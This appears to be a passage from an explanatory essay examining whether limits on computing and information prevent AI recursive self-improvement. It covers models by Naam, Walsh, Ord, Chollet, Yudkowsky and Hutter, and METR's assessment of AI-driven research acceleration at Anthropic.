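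Other local knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without ever having put it into words. Some of it is easy to collect. Anthropic describes a project on diagnosing rare diseases in which Claude's approach differed a lot from a clinician's. The researchers interviewed an expert, who could explain the diagnostic process even though nobody had written it down before. They recorded it step by step and taught it to Claude, which then performed well. An interview won't capture the feel of a surgeon's hands or a baker's sense of when dough is ready. A robot might learn skills like these through practice, but it would need suitable sensors and, for baking, many batches of dough.

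Information that people hide on purpose is harder to get, because they react to attempts to collect it. Suppose a seller would accept $80 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $100. An AI broker asks each for their limit and splits the difference. If both are honest, the price is $90. But the seller can get a higher price by claiming a limit of $95, and the buyer can get a lower one by claiming $85. If both try it, the broker wrongly concludes that no deal is possible. Faster thinking doesn't reveal the true limits, though the broker might guess them from past sales or from how the buyer and seller behave.

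The broker could also change the rules to give people a reason to be honest. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding less than the bicycle is worth to them. If it is worth $100 to one bidder and $85 to the next, both can safely bid those amounts, and the seller receives $85. The seller learns that the bicycle is worth $100 to the winner but can't charge that much, and so in effect pays $15 for the information.

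## Whether these costs stop AI from improving itself

The need for computing and information would limit AI less if AI systems could help build more capable systems, which then did the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Each new system might find methods that need less computing and experiments that yield more information, so it might overcome obstacles that stopped earlier ones.

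I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on AI improving itself. Good called the first machine to far surpass people at all intellectual work "the last invention that man need ever make". Ord notes that the argument assumes this step can repeat, with the first AI building a second and the second building a third. How far the process goes depends on how much each round adds, how long it takes and what it costs.

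### Naam's calculation

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam argues that as minds become more able, the work needed to design them grows faster than their ability to do that work. Suppose that designing a mind of ability A takes work proportional to A², so that a mind twice as able takes four times the work, and that the work a designer can do is proportional to its own ability. In the original version of the essay, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam concluded that an AI twice as able as the whole team that built it could design a mind only 70 per cent as able as itself. The AI does twice the team's work, which multiplies the ability of the result by √2, or about 1.41, and 1.41 is about 70 per cent of 2.

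This calculation uses the wrong starting point. The team, with ability 1, has already built a mind of ability 2. That mind can do twice the team's work, so it should produce a mind of ability 2 × √2, or about 2.83, which is 41 per cent better than itself. Naam's updated essay gives figures consistent with this: the new AI is 40 per cent more intelligent, the next gains 19 per cent, and the gains eventually add up to a doubling. A designer of ability A produces a mind of ability 2√A, so the sequence starting from the team runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approaches 4.

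Naam is right that this is "not a takeoff", but the process ends with a machine four times as able as the entire team that built the first AI, which may have had thousands of people. The model is an argument against an explosion, but it doesn't support the claim that machines will stay near human level.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* makes two objections to the original figure. An AI can copy its own files, so it can always easily produce a successor as able as itself. Its resources also aren't fixed, so it can use more computing for each new design. In the corrected model, ten copies that shared the work without loss would raise the final ability from 4 to 40. Real teams lose some effort to duplication and coordination, so the true figure would be lower.

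In Naam's model, each AI also designs its successor from nothing. If the AI could start from its own design and only had to work on the improvement, the sequence would run 2, 3.46, 5.09, 6.80, 8.57, with each gain closer to 2 than the last. The ceiling disappears, although the difficulty still grows as A². So the model plateaus because each AI starts afresh with a fixed budget, but AI developers don't start afresh each time or keep to a fixed budget.

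### When each gain is smaller than the last

Walsh makes a similar point with a simpler series. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, an AI can improve itself for ever without getting beyond double its original intelligence. If it starts at 1 and first gains 0.5, it goes to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on.

The limit depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is 90 per cent of the previous one, the same first gain of 0.5 leads to a limit of 6. If the gains shrink as 0.5, 0.5/2, 0.5/3, 0.5/4 and so on, there is no limit, but the AI passes double its original level at the fourth step and needs more than 12,000 steps to reach six times its original level. We therefore can't tell from diminishing returns alone whether there is a low limit, a high one or none.

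Walsh also objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. This objection doesn't depend on any series. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images, but this hadn't helped them improve their own learning algorithms. People had improved those algorithms, with difficulty. This was a fair description of AI at the time, and it is the objection that later evidence tests most directly.

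### The growth equation

Economists and AI researchers often describe self-improvement with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the ability of the AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and if r is above 1, it more than doubles it. The table shows how long A would take to grow from a starting value of 1 if k were 1 and we measured time in years.

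| r | Type of growth | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than linear | 49.5 | About 500,000 |
| 0 | Linear | 9 | 999 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 4.3 | 61 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 0.9 | 0.999 |

With r = 2, A rises without limit as the end of the first year approaches. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and every r above 1 produces one in this equation. No value of r puts a ceiling on A. Even when r is −1, so that each improvement makes the next one harder, A eventually passes any given level. Ord points out that this results from the equation's simple form, and that a more flexible equation can easily level off. But showing that r is below 1 isn't enough to show that growth has a limit, only that it is slow.

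In the version of Naam's model where each AI builds on its own design, r = 0. Each extra unit of ability, A, takes work proportional to A, and the AI works at a rate proportional to A, so A rises at a constant rate.

Naam also gives Intel as a real example of a feedback loop. The company used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran the software for designing the next ones. The time chips took to double in performance stayed roughly constant, which Naam reasonably treats as evidence against a sudden takeoff. But a constant doubling time is still exponential growth, and a quantity that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold in forty. Ord adds that the industry needed more and more labour to keep up this pace, so the loop would have run more slowly without the extra people.

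The economists' models include this rising need for labour. Two effects slow research down. Twice as many researchers working at once produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate some of each other's work, so output grows as the number of researchers to the power λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which reduces the speed of progress by a factor of A^β. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let A be the efficiency of the AI software. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, and the exponent becomes

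r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6, for example, a β of 0.4 gives r = 1.2 and a singularity, while a β of 0.8 gives r = 0.8 and growth slower than exponential. A modest error in measuring either λ or β could therefore reverse the forecast. Ord also warns that a model of this kind describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but leaves out any increase in intelligence, so it might understate what would happen.

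### The time each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time" and shows that this time determines whether growth can become vertical.

Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The times 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would be complete by then.

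Now suppose that no round can take less than a month, because someone has to make the chips or train the model. The rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. Only finitely many rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so the curve can't become vertical. Ord proves that this holds for any minimum time, however much each round adds. But in this example the computers would still double in speed every month from the sixth round onwards, or grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

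Ord thinks a minimum time is very likely. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Fast loops, such as redesigning the software, affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

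Ord's account of a possible explosion therefore has several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. It becomes faster than exponential as AI takes over and each round gets shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again, at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off. Ord stresses that growth can be dangerous without these changes in shape. If AI simply made research ten times faster, a decade's worth of progress would happen every year.

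### Chollet's bottleneck

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras neural network software, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes much of it. Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and tools, so improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't make the rest of a factory faster. He adds that people with very high IQs don't solve proportionally harder problems or take over the world. He thinks our environment is now the bottleneck, and that our brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. He also argues that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts hold it back, and he thinks this is why science advances at a roughly steady rate even though it keeps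 producing better tools for research.

Yudkowsky responds to the point about clever people by noting that human brains differ very little from one another. Nobody has a brain a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than average, so exceptional people don't show us what such a brain could do. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been wrong to infer that no primate could reach the Moon. He seems right that the range of human ability is poor evidence about a mind outside that range.

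Another of Yudkowsky's examples is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. It shows that an AI doesn't always need a culture to learn from. But a program can practise Go without any contact with the outside world, while an AI that designs other AIs has to train and test them, which takes time and chips. The example therefore isn't evidence against Chollet's claim about bottlenecks.

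Yudkowsky addresses that claim by imagining AI researchers who could think a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers and couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology. Chollet's view implies that AI would progress at about the same speed as before. Yudkowsky would expect it to progress perhaps 50 times faster, since the researchers would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. By contrast, giving today's researchers processors a thousand times faster might make progress at most five times faster.

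These numbers are guesses, but they make the disagreement precise. Everyone agrees that research needs both thought and experiments. Yudkowsky objects that Chollet moves from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that it slows everything down" without estimating the amount.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

Suppose that research output depends on computing power for experiments, K, and on research labour, L, as follows:

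output = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L).

If K and L are both 1, output is 1. If AI increases labour tenfold and computing power stays at 1, output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. A hundred times the labour gives 1.98. Output can't exceed 2 unless computing power also grows, because 0.5/L can't fall below zero however large L becomes.

If this formula is right, Yudkowsky's researchers would speed up progress by a factor of just under 2, not 50. But the formula is one member of a family, and others behave very differently. Economists describe them by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The general formula is

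output = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The worked example uses σ = 0.5. When σ = 1, the formula becomes √(KL). The table shows output for different amounts of labour, with K fixed at 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

So a moderate change in σ turns a trivial speed-up into an enormous one. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on four leading AI companies. In one version of their model, labour could easily replace computing power, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to advance the best AI models, labour could hardly replace it at all. It isn't surprising that the answer depended on the assumptions, given data from so few companies.

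The example also exaggerates the bottleneck by holding K fixed. An AI that chooses its experiments better learns more with the same chips, and the best system in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests used less than half the computing time that the best human experts did. If we count that efficiency as 2.3 times as much computing power, the limit in the worked example rises from 2 to 4.6. Better algorithms can also reduce the computing each experiment needs, and a company whose AI is profitable can buy more chips. These gains all have limits, but they raise the limit on the AI's progress while the AI is approaching it.

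More labour may also help less than it seems. Yudkowsky describes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people working together online, guided by four chess masters. He uses the game to show how badly people combine their efforts, and suggests that an AI could communicate within itself much faster than people can talk. But copies of an AI would still share blind spots, so adding more copies could help as little as adding players to the team that lost to Kasparov.

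### What has happened at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, draws on eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

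According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

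Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who saw that evidence, were unsure how to interpret it.

Even at the low end, the result counts against Walsh's objection that AI can get better at tasks without getting better at improving AI, and against the strong form of Chollet's view, in which extra thought makes no difference. It doesn't show how close the process is to a bottleneck. Suppose AI alone has raised the speed of research from 1 to 1.8. If σ is 0.5, that took nine times the labour, and further labour can add at most another 0.2. If σ is 0.8, it took only about 3.6 times the labour, and further labour can still raise the speed towards a limit of 16. Because the measured speed is the same in both cases, we would have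 to know how much AI had increased the labour, and how much of the improvement came from extra computing power for experiments, to tell them apart.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence for the more optimistic values of σ, since researchers close to a hard limit would probably notice that they spent most of their time waiting for chips. But a bottleneck can also appear late, because faster thinking helps while people still do much of the thinking, and waits for computing power may grow only once AI does nearly all of it.

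Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling of speed doesn't show that the speed will double again. Suppose that research sped up only because the AI had improved. If the AI's ability had tripled by the time its speed of improvement doubled, the growth equation would give r = 0.63, and growth would be slower than exponential. If its ability had risen by only half, r would be 1.7, which leads to a singularity in the equation. We can't tell which case is correct because there is no agreed scale for measuring ability. Ord adds that even accurate measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns may rise or fall later.

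### Where improvement would stop

No one in this debate needs to believe that AI can improve for ever. Ord lists several ceilings that could end the process:

- the limits of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments and can't predict every chaotic system
- the limits of what intelligence can achieve with the available matter and energy
- the limits of silicon chips, which may be far below the physical limits of computing
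- the limits of neural networks, which may be far below the best possible algorithms
- the limits of the training data, especially on subjects that people find hard to put into words
- earlier limits, if the first AI lacks something it needs to get further.

Chaos, hard problems and the difficulty of getting information create the first ceiling. The other five are lower, and an AI may reach one of them long before reaching the limits of intelligence. None of the six is necessarily tied to human ability, but the limit on training data is the most likely to be near it, because people produced most of the data. For example, an AI might learn everything people have written about running a hospital and then have little further experience to learn from.

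Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, examines the highest of these ceilings mathematically. Hutter scores an agent's intelligence from 0 to 1 by how well it achieves goals on average across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes optimal decisions but would need infinite computing power, has the highest possible score. That score is an upper bound on intelligence, by this measure, that real machines can approach but never reach.

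The existence of a maximum doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because people may be far below it. Hutter finds no good argument that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, and doubts that they are, but can't rule it out. If they were, a superintelligence would differ from us mainly in speed and in how much information it had. People could then record what it did, play the recording back slowly and follow its reasoning.

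Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible if computing power is fixed, even if algorithms improve. Since 2012, better algorithms have provided a large share of AI's progress, so there was a lot of room to improve on the same hardware. This doesn't refute Hutter, because developers found many of those algorithms by running experiments on a rapidly growing supply of chips.

Whether a bounded process ends near human level depends on the height of the bound. A common equation for growth that levels off is

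dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M),

where M is the ceiling. Let human ability be 1. If M is 2, growth has already slowed to half its natural rate when the AI reaches human level. If M is 1,000, growth at that point is only 0.1 per cent slower than it would be with no ceiling at all, and the slowdown becomes obvious only when the AI is hundreds of times more able than people. Both curves have the same S shape, and both show diminishing returns towards the end.

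If the ceiling were just above human level, improvement should slow down as AI matched people at more tasks. METR found the opposite at Anthropic, at least on well-defined tasks. This evidence isn't conclusive, because growing help from AI could hide a slowdown, but a low ceiling should eventually make the slowdown visible.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* goes further and claims that wherever the improvements stop, it will be above human level. That is too strong as a general rule, because some of Ord's ceilings could be below human level for particular tasks. Yudkowsky makes the safer point that a limit shouldn't reassure us until we know how high it is. A supernova's heat is finite, for example, but it would still kill anyone nearby, even in a protective suit.

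The ceiling may also differ between kinds of work. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answers, and Ord expects that performance may level off on tasks where it can't. Even unlimited computing efficiency might then leave an AI no better than people at some tasks. It could be far above human level at mathematics and programming but still have to learn about hospitals and governments through the same slow experience that people do.
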